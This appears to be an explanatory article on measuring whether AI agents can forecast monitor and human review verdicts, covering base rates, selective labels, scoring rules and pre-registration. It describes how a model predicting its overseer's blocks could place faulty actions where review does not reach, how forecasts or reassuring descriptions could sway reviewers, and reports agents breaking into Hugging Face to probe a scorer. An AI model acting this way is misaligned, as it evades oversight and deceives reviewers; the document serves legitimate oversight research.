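# Testing whether an AI model can predict its overseers' review decisions

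## What it means for a model to anticipate a review

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and send requests. With many agents, a person or a second program reviews an action before it takes effect and either allows or blocks it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual operations while the agent is working. A model anticipates a review when it predicts whether the reviewer will allow the action. Researchers can measure how well it does this by comparing the probabilities it states with the reviewer's actual decisions.

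Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code. Some branches exist only on the developer's own machine, others on a server that the whole team shares. The agent finds the branches on the server whose names match a pattern and proposes a command to delete them. The developer sees a prompt like the one in Anthropic's documentation, with the command, a short description of it, the line "This command requires approval", and a question asking whether to proceed. For the sake of measurement, suppose the agent also writes down, before she answers, a probability of 0.3 that she will say no. She notices that the command would affect the shared server, and says no.

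The developer is the *overseer*, meaning whoever or whatever reviews a model's action. An automatic overseer, usually another model that scores or flags actions, is called a *monitor*. The developer's answer is the *verdict*, recorded as 1 for a flag or rejection and 0 for an approval. The agent's 0.3 is the *forecast*, a probability, stated before the verdict, that the overseer will flag or reject the action. A single verdict cannot show whether 0.3 was right. But if the agent gives 0.3 to a hundred commands and its forecasts are accurate, the developer should reject about thirty of them. Scoring formulas can turn such comparisons into one number.

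The *approval base rate* is the share of actions in a defined group that the overseer approves. It depends heavily on how the group is defined. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so the same people have very different base rates for the two. Care in one kind of review also does not necessarily carry over to another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 202 developers, 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. A forecast therefore has to specify both the overseer and what is being reviewed.

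### Flags, approvals and catches

"Will this pass review?" can mean whether a monitor will flag the action, whether a human will approve it, or whether a reviewer will catch a real fault in it. A log of verdicts can record flags and approvals. A *catch* is a flag or rejection of an action that somebody knows, independently of the verdict, to be wrong, so the log alone cannot show which verdicts are catches.

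The branch deletion shows how the three can differ. Claude Code has a setting called auto mode, in which a monitor decides in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on a real incident like this one and explains that the monitor would block the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on her own machine. Suppose that another developer, working without auto mode and forty prompts into the afternoon, presses "yes" to the same command. The command and the two decisions are now fixed, but whether each decision was right depends on what was on the server. If a colleague kept unfinished work on one of those branches, the deletion was wrong, so the monitor caught a fault that the developer missed. If the branches were all abandoned and the developer had meant the shared ones from the start,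 the monitor raised a false alarm and the developer was right to approve.

Anthropic has measured how much a monitor and human reviewers can differ on the same actions. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one (only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run). The research vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands. The published totals are enough to work out how often each of the four combinations of tester and auto mode decisions occurred.

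| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Every command in the table was dangerous by design, so every block was correct. The monitor blocked 89% of them and the testers 13.6%. A well-informed forecaster would therefore have given the same commands an average probability of being blocked near 0.89 when the monitor was the overseer and near 0.14 when a tester was. A model that gave one number for "review" in general would have been badly off for at least one of them. The size of the gap should be treated with some caution, because Anthropic sells the product and the testers worked in a study environment on code that was not theirs, with less at stake than a developer has on her own project. Still, the monitor blocked 800 commands that the testers allowed, while the testers blocked only 6 that the monitor allowed, and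 that difference is hard to explain by the setting alone.

Faults are rare in ordinary traffic, which is another reason a flag may not mean a real fault. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that its monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. If, for illustration, 100 in every 100,000 actions were wrong, the monitor would flag 83 of those and about 400 of the 99,900 sound ones, so roughly five in six flags would be false alarms. A model could predict most of these flags by learning which kinds of command the monitor tends to flag, even if it could not identify which commands do harm. The 17% figure is uncertain because it rests on 52 cases, all from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so it excludes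 oversteps that nobody noticed.

Monitors also flag sound work for reasons that have little to do with the work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers of recommendations, some of which came with a trace, a written account of the steps behind them. The odds that an overseer would reject a correct recommendation were 2.8 times as high with a detailed trace as with no trace. One overseer, qwen3-next-80b, reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it accepted one, so its confidence was almost no help in spotting the error. A forecaster has to allow for that overseer's reaction to detailed traces when predicting its flags, but not when predicting faults in the work.

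Human approval has its own sources of noise. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, concludes from earlier research that showing people a prompt does not ensure that they understand the request or weigh its consequences. A developer may approve an action because they judge it safe, or only because they want to get on with their work. But users also know things that a monitor cannot observe. Wang and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete all temporary files in a project directory. Whether that is safe depends on how the user has set up the project. They argue that even a perfect model could not resolve such cases, because the request lacks the necessary information. If so, some human decisions will remain unpredictable from the request alone, however capable the forecaster is.

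Most of these distinctions would disappear if the reviewer were ideal. *Knowing What You Know* (2026), which offers a theory of what makes a reviewer valuable, describes the ideal reviewer as someone who overrides the model on exactly the items it gets wrong and defers on the rest. A model could predict this reviewer's decisions just by knowing which items it got wrong, without knowing anything about the reviewer. Real reviewers make mistakes, so a model that forecasts their decisions well may know its own errors or may know the reviewer's habits. These two kinds of knowledge lead to different forecasts only when the reviewer rejects a sound action or approves a faulty one, so a test with few such cases can hardly tell them apart.

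### Why a run of correct guesses proves little

If the agent in the opening case had forecast twenty verdicts in a row correctly, that would be weak evidence that it could anticipate a review, because the approval base rate is high. If users approve 97% of prompts, and the prompts are independent of one another, a rule that always answers "she will approve", without using a model or looking at the command, has a 54% chance of getting twenty in a row right.

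Rejections can be just as easy to predict. Overseers refuse some kinds of action nearly every time, and the reason is often public. For example, Anthropic says that auto mode's monitor is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A model that predicts a block there has shown that it can recognise the category. Predicting which of two deletions an overseer will stop and which she will allow is much harder, and cases that are almost always approved or almost always rejected don't test whether the model can do it.

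People are also more likely to hear about correct guesses than wrong ones. A forecaster with no skill might pick 3% of prompts at random and predict that the user will reject them. Over 1,000 prompts, with users rejecting 3%, it would make about 30 such predictions, and on average one would be correct. People are likely to retell the correct one as a case where the agent foresaw an objection that nobody expected. They are unlikely to mention the 29 false predictions or the 29 or so rejections that the forecaster missed, and there is no record of these errors unless somebody wrote down all the forecasts beforehand.

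The review process itself can create a selection effect, even when no one is choosing which cases to recount. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) formally models a process in which an automated auditor flags answers it considers wrong and a judge then rules on them. It treats the flag, the judge's possibly mistaken verdict and the true state of the answer as separate quantities. Flagged answers always go to the judge, but unflagged ones go at a lower rate, so the answers with a ruling are not a representative sample of all answers. Someone who checked forecasts only against the judge's rulings would see an unusually contested part of the work and could overrate or underrate the forecaster.

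### Why the ability matters for oversight

A catch rate describes the actions on which it was measured. Auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and people may reasonably expect a similar rate on other commands of that sort. This assumes that oversight does not affect where the agent's faulty actions occur. A system that could predict which actions its overseer will stop might behave differently where it expects no objection. Its faults would then be concentrated in the work that the review does not reach, and the measured rate would overstate the protection even though the overseer was as careful as before.

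The same knowledge also has helpful uses. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model can predict the scores that another model will give its answers, and lists uses for the prediction: choosing the best of several drafts, holding back when a low score is likely, or passing a difficult request to a stronger model. In the branch case, an agent that puts the chance of a rejection at 0.3 has a good reason to ask first whether the developer means the shared server too. She can answer in a few seconds, while a wrong deletion might destroy a week of a colleague's work. But the benefit can't always be separated from the risk. An agent that always chose the action its overseer would rate highest would do well wherever the overseer judges well, but it would also take bad actions when the overseer mistakenly rated them highest.

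*Control-relevant capability* here means predictive skill that could change how far people can rely on a review. A model has predictive skill if it does better than a forecaster who knows only the approval rates or applies some equally simple rule. Much of what a model can predict is not control-relevant. For example, it is easy to predict that a developer will let the agent run the project's tests, and this has no effect on how far people can rely on the review. Predicting which faulty actions a particular overseer tends to approve would affect that reliance a good deal. The term covers only what a model can do, and a forecasting test does not show whether the model would ever use the ability against its overseer.

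In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents' work. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but as far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI had never built that check.

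## Choosing the verdicts, the cases and the forecaster

A forecasting test must start with a particular overseer who will make a decision and an event that will either happen or not. The agents in the Hugging Face case expected a check that did not exist, and nobody can score a forecast about such a check. The test's designers then decide what the forecaster may see, which actions it forecasts and who chooses those actions. A careless choice at any of these points can make an unskilled forecaster look good or a skilled one look bad.

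### The overseer and the event

A prediction such as "This reviewer rejects this action within 24 hours" can be scored because it specifies the person, the action, the decision and the deadline. "Will this pass review?" is too vague. Without a deadline, an unanswered request could stay open indefinitely, and researchers could stop counting whenever the score looked best. When the overseer is a monitor, the definition should include the model version and its instructions, since new instructions may change its decisions. Human reviewers change too. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 33.6% of the 107 who answered the permissions questions said they had become less careful about requests over time. A forecaster that learned from a developer's verdicts in January may be out of date by June because her habits have changed.

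How a request reaches the reviewer also matters. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise the same simulated day of agent actions under one of three permission designs. When the software asked them about actions that went beyond the assigned task, they approved 40% under one design and 67% under another. Part of the gap may reflect which people saw the prompts, because in the 67% design the software asked people about an action only if a rule they had written earlier told it to. Even so, a forecaster needs to know more than that a user will review the action.

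Reviewers often do more than approve or reject. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a maintainer either merges or closes. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged pull requests written by coding agents. In 28 of them a reviewer had added corrections before merging, and in another 28 the agent had revised its work after a reviewer's comments. A log that records only "merged" would count all 56 as approvals of what the agent first submitted. A sensible rule is to base the verdict on the action as submitted. The verdict is 1 if the reviewer changes what the action does before approving it, and 0 if she only tidies the wording of a comment. Other rules are defensible, but the designers must choose one before they see the forecasts, or they may classify doubtful cases in the forecaster's favour.

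Partial approvals need the same kind of rule. Suppose the agent asks to delete five branches and the developer allows four. The designers can treat this as five actions with a forecast for each, or as one action with a single forecast of whether she rejects any part of it. If she has an independent 10% chance of rejecting each deletion, she has a 41% chance of rejecting at least one. A forecaster that gave the probability of the wrong event would be far off, even with a perfect model of her decisions.

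A rejection can also mean several things. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed prefers to carry out deletions personally even when they are justified, so rejecting the agent's request doesn't always mean rejecting the deletion. The same researchers recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. Of the 353 rejected pull requests that Peralta and colleagues examined, 35.7% showed a visible failure in the agent's work, 31.2% ended for workflow reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. All 353 count if the event to predict is "the maintainer closes this request", but if it is "the maintainer finds a fault", 126 clearly count and it is unknown how many of the 117 unexplained rejections do.

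How researchers count missing answers can change the base rate more than anything else. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 requests, approves 60, rejects 10 and never answers 30. The rejection rate is 10% if silence counts as no rejection, about 14% if the researchers drop the unanswered requests, and 40% if silence counts as a rejection. The safest approach is to record silence as a separate outcome and report the forecaster's score under each of these codings. If the codings lead to different conclusions about the forecaster, the test is inconclusive.

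### What the forecaster may see

A forecaster might see only the proposed action, or it might also see the written review policy, or the overseer's past verdicts as well. A forecaster that sees only the action has to rely on general knowledge of what reviewers object to. With the policy, it can predict some verdicts by applying the written rules. For example, if the policy forbids deletions on the shared server, the forecaster only has to recognise such a deletion. Past verdicts let it learn the base rate and the overseer's habits, including habits that contradict the policy.

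Running the same cases at each level of information shows where a model's skill comes from. If its forecasts improve only after it sees past verdicts, it is learning about this particular overseer. Whether that skill is control-relevant depends partly on how many of a developer's past verdicts the agent can see, which ranges from none early in their first session to many when it has access to months of logs.

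The designers should list exactly what the forecaster receives. Yan's study is a useful example. In one of its designs, a language model decided ahead of time which of the 18 scripted actions a person would have to approve. The model received the user's task, the preceding scene, the current request and a neutral description of the action. Yan withheld the assistant's scripted dialogue and the labels marking which actions went too far. A forecasting test should withhold the equivalent clues: the verdict, anything written after it, and any file name or format that reveals a planted case. Any simple rule that the model has to beat should receive the same information.

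No list of what the overseer knows will be complete. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) calls the unrecorded considerations behind human decisions "intangibles". Before concluding from a low score that the model cannot predict the overseer, researchers should therefore ask what she knew that the list left out.

### Natural, planted and balanced cases

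The most direct way to choose cases is to randomly sample the actions the agent proposes. This natural traffic shows how well the forecaster does on the mix of actions the overseer reviews. But rejections are scarce, so even a large sample contains few to learn from. Natural traffic also can't show how well a model forecasts catches, because verdicts alone don't identify them.

Planted cases solve this problem. A planted case is a test action, known in advance to be acceptable or wrong, that researchers insert among ordinary ones. Yan's simulated day was similar, except that the whole day was scripted. Of its actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned task and 7 went beyond it. Participants saw the actions in one of two orders, which kept the 7 from clustering at the end.

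The labels on planted cases are less certain than they look. One of Yan's 7 overreaching actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 people who had to approve every action allowed it. The call exceeded the task, but many people would probably be happy for an assistant to make it. Yan therefore separates whether the task authorised an action from whether the person wanted it. A forecaster that predicts approval of the call is right about the verdict, but whether that approval counts as a missed fault depends on the designers' standard. Planted faults can also be too frequent. They made up 39% of Yan's day, far more than in ordinary work, and reviewers who keep meeting faults may start to look harder. Anthropic's tester study avoided this by planting a single dangerous command in each session.

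A balanced set contains equal numbers of rejected and approved actions. It gives researchers many rejections, which helps them measure *discrimination*, or how well the forecasts separate the actions the overseer rejects from those she approves. But balancing changes the base rate, which can badly distort *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

Suppose an overseer rejects 500 of 10,000 actions. The forecaster gave 200 of these actions a 30% probability of rejection, and the overseer rejected 60 of the 200, so these forecasts matched the actual rejection rate exactly. Researchers then build a balanced set from all 500 rejections and a random 500 of the 9,500 approvals, or one approval in 19. The set includes all 60 of the rejected actions with a 30% forecast, but only about 7 of the 140 approved ones. In this set, the overseer rejected about 89%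 of the actions with a 30% forecast, so the forecaster wrongly appears far too confident of approval.

The general correction uses odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

new odds = old odds × (odds of rejection in the new set ÷ odds of rejection in the old set)

For a forecast of 0.30, the old odds are 0.43. Raising the rejection rate from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, to 8.1, which is a probability of 0.89. The formula holds only if the researchers sampled at random within the rejections and within the approvals.

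Researchers should therefore judge calibration at the rejection rate that the forecaster was told or could have learned. They can tell it that half the cases are rejections, or let it learn this from feedback on earlier cases. They can also collect forecasts on natural traffic, draw the balanced set afterwards, and count each approval 19 times when they check calibration. This order also lets them collect forecasts before the verdicts exist, which they couldn't do if they had to balance the set by verdict first. Discrimination needs no such correction if they remove approvals at random, because that does not change how the remaining ones compare with the rejections. If they instead keep the approvals that most resemble rejections, the test becomes harder, which may be what they want, but they can't compare its result with one from natural traffic.

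### Who chooses the actions

An agent that chooses its own actions can get a better score without predicting any better. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the verdict, averaged over all cases, so lower is better. If the true probability of rejection is p and the agent states p, its expected score is p(1 − p). That is 0.21 for the branch deletion, where p is 0.30, and 0.029 for a command that only lists the branches, where p is 0.03. An agent that only lists branches therefore has an expected score about one-seventh that of an agent that only proposes such deletions, even if both know the developer equally well.

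Changing the scoring formula does not remove the problem. Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that all such rules give better expected scores when the outcome is closer to certain. The incentive also does not reliably favour good actions, since an action the overseer is sure to reject is as predictable as one she is sure to approve.

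The problem gets worse when the forecasts themselves influence which action goes ahead. Hudson repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm, who studied decisions based on an expert's forecasts. One action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and the other a 25% chance. The decision maker picks whichever has the higher forecast, and the expert's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happens. If the expert is honest, the decision maker picks the better action, and the expected score is log 0.5, about −0.69. If the expert claims that the better action has only a 20% chance but honestly forecasts 25% for the worse one, the decision maker picks the worse one, and the expected score rises to about −0.56. The false forecast doesn't lower the score because nobody takes the action it describes. A coding agent that drafts three commands, forecasts the verdict on each and submits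 one is in much the same position, because two of its forecasts are never compared with a verdict.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fix this for a single expert if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. The decision maker can instead choose partly at random, so that every action has some chance of going ahead. But as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains, the decision maker must then sometimes take actions that the forecasts rate as worse. Few developers would accept this where the worse action might destroy a colleague's work. Hudson instead proposes having two or more forecasters compete to predict the same action, with each receiving its own score minus the average of the others. A more predictable action raises everyone's score equally, so no forecaster gains by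 steering towards it. The main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and the supporting experiments use a toy environment. Still, a test can easily apply the idea by comparing the model with another forecaster on the same actions.

The simplest solution is a fixed set of actions that other people wrote and the forecaster cannot change. It also lets researchers compare models, since every model gets the same cases. But it can't show how well a model predicts reviews of its own work. The model might have more information about its own habits than an outsider does, or it might miss the same errors when forecasting that it missed when doing the work.

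A good test therefore also includes the model's own actions. The researchers can collect these in sessions where nobody asks for forecasts, then ask the model for forecasts in a new session. They also give the same actions to a second forecaster. Suppose the model's Brier score is 0.12 on the fixed set and 0.05 on its own actions. If the second forecaster also scores 0.12 and 0.05, the verdicts on the model's own actions were easier to predict. If the second forecaster scores 0.12 and 0.09, the model has some advantage on its own actions.

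The risk of deliberate steering depends on how developers trained the model. Hudson describes several ways a model could come to influence outcomes to improve its score, including an internal search for the prediction with the best expected score, and competition between models that keeps the best scorers. There is less reason to expect this if nobody has trained or selected the model on its forecasts. Whatever causes the model's choices, reviews of cautious and bold actions still differ in how hard they are to predict.

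### Why the overseer should not see the forecast

If the developer sees "30% chance that you will reject this" beside the command, she may look more closely and find a reason to refuse, or she may assume that the agent has already weighed the risk, and approve. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), notes that the influence can also make the prediction false.

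Perdomo and colleagues analyze forecasts of a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Their formulas also apply to a developer's verdict. Suppose she rejects 70% of some kind of command when the forecast on her screen is an uninformative 50%, and her rejection rate rises by two points for every ten points added to the forecast. A forecast of 75% then matches her rejection rate exactly, and its expected Brier score is 0.188. A forecast of 83% scores slightly better, at 0.183, although she then rejects only 77%. The exaggerated forecast makes her verdict more predictable, which lowers the expected score by more than the error of six or seven points raises it.

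Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this problem is general. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the honest forecast does not get the best score, and under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. They also show that, for a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the example above, the strength is 0.2 and the distance is 33 points, so the limit is about 6.7 points, and the forecast of 83% reaches it.

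Special scoring rules can make the error on a yes-or-no event arbitrarily small, but they weight accuracy enormously more near some probabilities than near others, which would make them impractical. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can do this when there are three or more outcomes, such as approve, edit and reject. Hiding the forecast removes its influence on the outcome, and any strictly proper rule then works as intended.

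Forecasts can be well calibrated and still influence the decisions they predict. The 75% forecast was perfectly calibrated, yet the developer's rejection rate was 70% when the forecast gave her no information. In another example by Oesterheld and colleagues, readers decide whether to withdraw their savings after a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability of a run. To measure this influence, researchers can show the forecast for a random share of actions, hide it for the rest, and compare the rejection rates.

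Hiding the number may not be enough if the agent also writes the description that the reviewer reads. An agent that expects approval could help its forecast come true by describing the command in reassuring terms. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) studies paid advisers whose reports may influence a decision, and argues that a report "must not write its own answer key". In a forecasting test, a fixed template or an independent writer should therefore supply the description, as in Yan's study.

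The forecaster may also have a stake in the verdict. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) observes that Othman and Sandholm assumed an expert with no interest in which decision the decision maker takes. That assumption may fail for an agent whose training rewarded finished tasks, since a rejection gets in the way of finishing. Della Penna gives a condition under which honest reporting survives such a stake:

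γ > D + 2Lε

Here γ is how much reward the forecaster would lose by making a false report if its report could not affect the verdict used for scoring. D is the most it could gain by swaying the decision, L is how strongly its reward depends on the verdict, and ε is how far its own report can shift that verdict. Larger rewards for accuracy raise γ and L together, so they can outweigh the forecaster's gain from swaying the decision (D) but not its influence over the verdict (ε), which designers have to reduce directly.

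In everyday use, the developer may benefit from seeing the forecast. A second reviewer who has not seen it can judge a random share of the actions, and the researchers can score those forecasts against the second verdict. In Della Penna's model, the forecaster's effective influence falls in proportion to the share of cases handled this way. The forecasts must now predict whether a reviewer of this kind rejects the action, rather than whether the developer does, so the method works well only if the two reviewers usually agree.

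### Actions that nobody reviews

Many actions never receive a verdict. Wang and colleagues describe agent systems in which a user can click "always allow", or in which actions inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, go ahead automatically. The verdicts people do give can be very unrepresentative of all actions. In the version of Yan's study with an automatic reviewer, the reviewer let 8 of the 18 actions through and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. Actions that went too far therefore made up 70% of those the participant judged, compared with 39% of all actions.

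Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of bail, where a court can't learn whether a defendant would fail to appear unless the judge releases them. The same problem arose earlier in medicine. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts, estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients get the more definitive test for the disease.

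Review records lack verdicts on actions nobody reviewed and outcomes for actions that were blocked, so nobody learns whether the blocked actions would have done harm. D'Amour describes how missing outcomes affected a lender that wanted to evaluate an AI system against its loan officers. The lender could use repayment records to see who was right when the officers had approved a loan that the system would have refused, but it had no such records when the officers had refused a loan that the system would have approved. Planted cases avoid this problem because the researchers know beforehand which actions are wrong. To address missing verdicts, reviewers can check a random sample of the actions they would otherwise skip.

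Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are high-risk. The overseer reviews all 100 and rejects 30. She also reviews a random 90 of the other 900 and rejects 2.

| | Actions | Reviewed | Rejected | Weight | Estimated rejections if she reviewed all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 100 | 100 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Other | 900 | 90 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 190 | 32 | | 50 |

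The naive rejection rate is 32 out of 190, or 16.8%. This is too high for the agent's work as a whole, because high-risk actions make up more than half of the reviewed actions but only a tenth of the total. Weighting each reviewed action by one divided by its chance of review corrects for this. High-risk actions were always reviewed, so each counts once. Every other action had a 1 in 10 chance of review, so each reviewed one counts ten times. The estimate is then 50 rejections in 1,000 actions, or 5%.

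The forecast scores need the same weights. Suppose the model gave every high-risk action a 30% chance of rejection and every other action 2%. Its average Brier score over the 190 reviewed actions is 0.121. With the weights, its estimated score over all 1,000 is 0.041. The unweighted score makes the model look about three times worse than it is, only because the reviewed actions were harder to predict.

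The weighted estimate depends heavily on the two rejections in the random sample, each of which counts as ten. With one such rejection the estimate would have been 4%, and with four it would have been 7%. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends a similar design for checking labels that an AI model has assigned to records, in which people read every record that the model flags or classes as ambiguous and a random sample of the rest. According to the paper, checking only the flagged records is common practice but misses the errors among the others. A small sample may still be inconclusive. In one of the paper's cases, a pilot of 400 records found only four misses, too few for the paper's method to give an answer.

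*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that when an automatic score determines which cases people audit, a simple average of the audits can stay wrong however many there are. If the overseer in the example had picked the 90 ordinary actions that looked most suspicious, she might have rejected 9 of them. Multiplying by ten would give an estimate of 90 rejections among the ordinary actions, where the random sample suggested about 20. If she had reviewed only the high-risk actions, the data would show only that she would have rejected between 30 and 930 of the 1,000.

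*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions for getting exact estimates from selective data. The choice of which cases to review must depend only on recorded information and chance, and every kind of case must have some probability of being reviewed. Ordinary review logs often fail the first condition, because a developer may look twice at a command for a reason she never writes down. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when there is no hidden information. For example, if a user has clicked "always allow" for every test run, the log contains no verdicts on test runs, and reweighting the other verdicts cannot make up for that.

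A lottery with known odds satisfies both conditions, as long as it can override "always allow". In the example, it gives the overseer 90 extra prompts per 1,000 actions. The draw should come after the model's forecast, so that the model cannot treat the selected actions differently. The extra prompts should look like any others and appear before the action takes effect. A developer who knows she is taking part in an audit, or who judges a deletion the day after it happened, is making a different decision from the one the model was asked to forecast.

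## Recording forecasts before the verdict

A forecast is evidence of foresight only if the forecaster recorded it before the verdict. When a company tests its own model, outsiders usually can't check this, because the same people hold the forecasts and the verdicts and decide what to publish. A *pre-committed log* is a record of forecasts that researchers finalize before the verdicts exist and cannot later change without being noticed.

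Without such a log, researchers can revise a forecast once they know the answer, leave out cases that went badly, or choose whichever scoring method gives the best result. The verdict can also get into the material the model reads before it forecasts. All of this can happen without dishonesty. For example, an agent that gives each of 100 commands a 30% chance of rejection has a Brier score of 0.21 if the developer rejects 30 of them. If the researchers later exclude ten of the rejections because the developer seemed distracted that day, the score improves to 0.18, even though the forecasts are the same.

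### The Supreme Court Forecasting Project

Scholars had mostly tested their theories of courts on past cases, where hindsight is hard to rule out. In *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, Ruger, Kim and colleagues (2004) instead tried to predict the outcome of every case that the US Supreme Court heard in the term beginning in October 2002, comparing a statistical model with a panel of legal experts. They posted all the forecasts on a public website before the lawyers argued each case, as the same team explains in a shorter article, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004).

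The model learned from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. It used only six features of a case, such as the subject, the type of party on each side, and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. The 83 experts, 38 of whom had clerked for the justices, could use any information they liked. Both predicted whether the Court would affirm or reverse the lower court's ruling. The model was right in 51 of 68 cases (75.0%), and the experts in 101 of 171 predictions (59.1%). The two were almost equally accurate on the votes of individual justices, at 66.7% for the model and 67.9% for the experts.

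The early posting makes it hard to attribute the model's success to hindsight, but a much simpler rule would have done about as well. The Court reversed or vacated the ruling below in 59 of the 80 cases it decided by opinion that term, or 74%, according to *9TH CIRCUIT*, a post on the blog Outside the Beltway. If the rate was similar in the project's 68 cases, always predicting "reverse" would have been right about 50 times, one fewer than the model and far more than the experts. The plan that Washington University posted during the term compared only the model and the experts.

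The project also had to correct its forecasts after the rulings. In July 2003 Washington University (2003) announced that a programming error had given the model some wrong details, such as which region's appeals court a case came from. The correction changed 13 of the posted forecasts, seven from "affirm" to "reverse" and six from "reverse" to "affirm". If all 13 were among the 68 scored cases, the correction could have moved the model's accuracy by as much as 19 percentage points. The team said that the model had not changed since the start of the term, and it published the code so that others could repeat the calculation. This makes the correction believable, but the team published the model's decision rules only in July, so outsiders couldn't confirm that these were the rules of the previous October.

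A later test can handle such errors better by freezing the model and its inputs along with the forecasts. If someone then finds a bug, the researchers report the corrected forecasts separately and score the original ones as the main result, because a system that misreads its inputs has made a worse forecast.

Other choices arose after the term began. Washington University had planned for three experts per case, which always produces a majority. But there were only about 2.5 predictions per case, and in seven cases the only two experts disagreed. Martin and colleagues report the comparison under different ways of handling these ties. They give a *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least this large if the model and the experts were equally accurate. Researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

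| How to count the experts | Experts' accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Every prediction separately | 59.1% | 0.025 |
| Majority in each case, ties count as wrong | 58.8% | 0.067 |
| Majority in each case, ties assumed right at the experts' average rate | 64.7% | 0.262 |

So the same forecasts and rulings can give a significant result or a clearly insignificant one. Martin and colleagues published all three, but a less careful team could have reported only the first.

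They also left out eight of the 76 cases argued. The Court dismissed three without an opinion and split evenly on two, and the team found the other three too ambiguous to code. One of those three was *Virginia v. Black*, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Granted & Noted List* records as "affirmed in part, vacated in part, and remanded". Including the three ambiguous cases would put the model's accuracy between 72% and 76%, depending on how many it got right. The effect is small, but it could decide whether the model beats a rule that scores 74%.

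### Keeping the verdict out of the forecast

If a model's forecast is recorded before the reviewer decides, the verdict cannot leak to the model. When researchers use past verdicts, they have to find and block every way the model might learn the answer. An agent's session history may include the developer's "no", a later message may contain an apology for the rejected command, or the model's training data may cover the period when the verdicts were given.

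*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) reports that a language model trained on fifteen years of Supreme Court material predicted 82% of case outcomes in the term that began in October 2024. The paper appeared in April 2026, well after the Court had decided those cases. Unless someone recorded and dated the forecasts before the rulings, readers must trust that the researcher kept the rulings, and any discussion of them, out of the model's training data.

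The description of a case can also leak its outcome. In *What's Law Got to Do With It?*, a critique of the Supreme Court project, Sherry (2004), one of the project's experts, notes that an outside specialist recoded about 34 of the cases and gave 16 of them different codes from the team's. Some of this recoding was done after the rulings. Because a ruling highlights some issues and plays down others, someone who classifies a case afterwards may be inferring its subject from the ruling. According to the project's notice, its method of coding pending cases never changed, so the later codes may not have affected the forecasts. Fixing each case description at the same time as the forecast would have settled the question.

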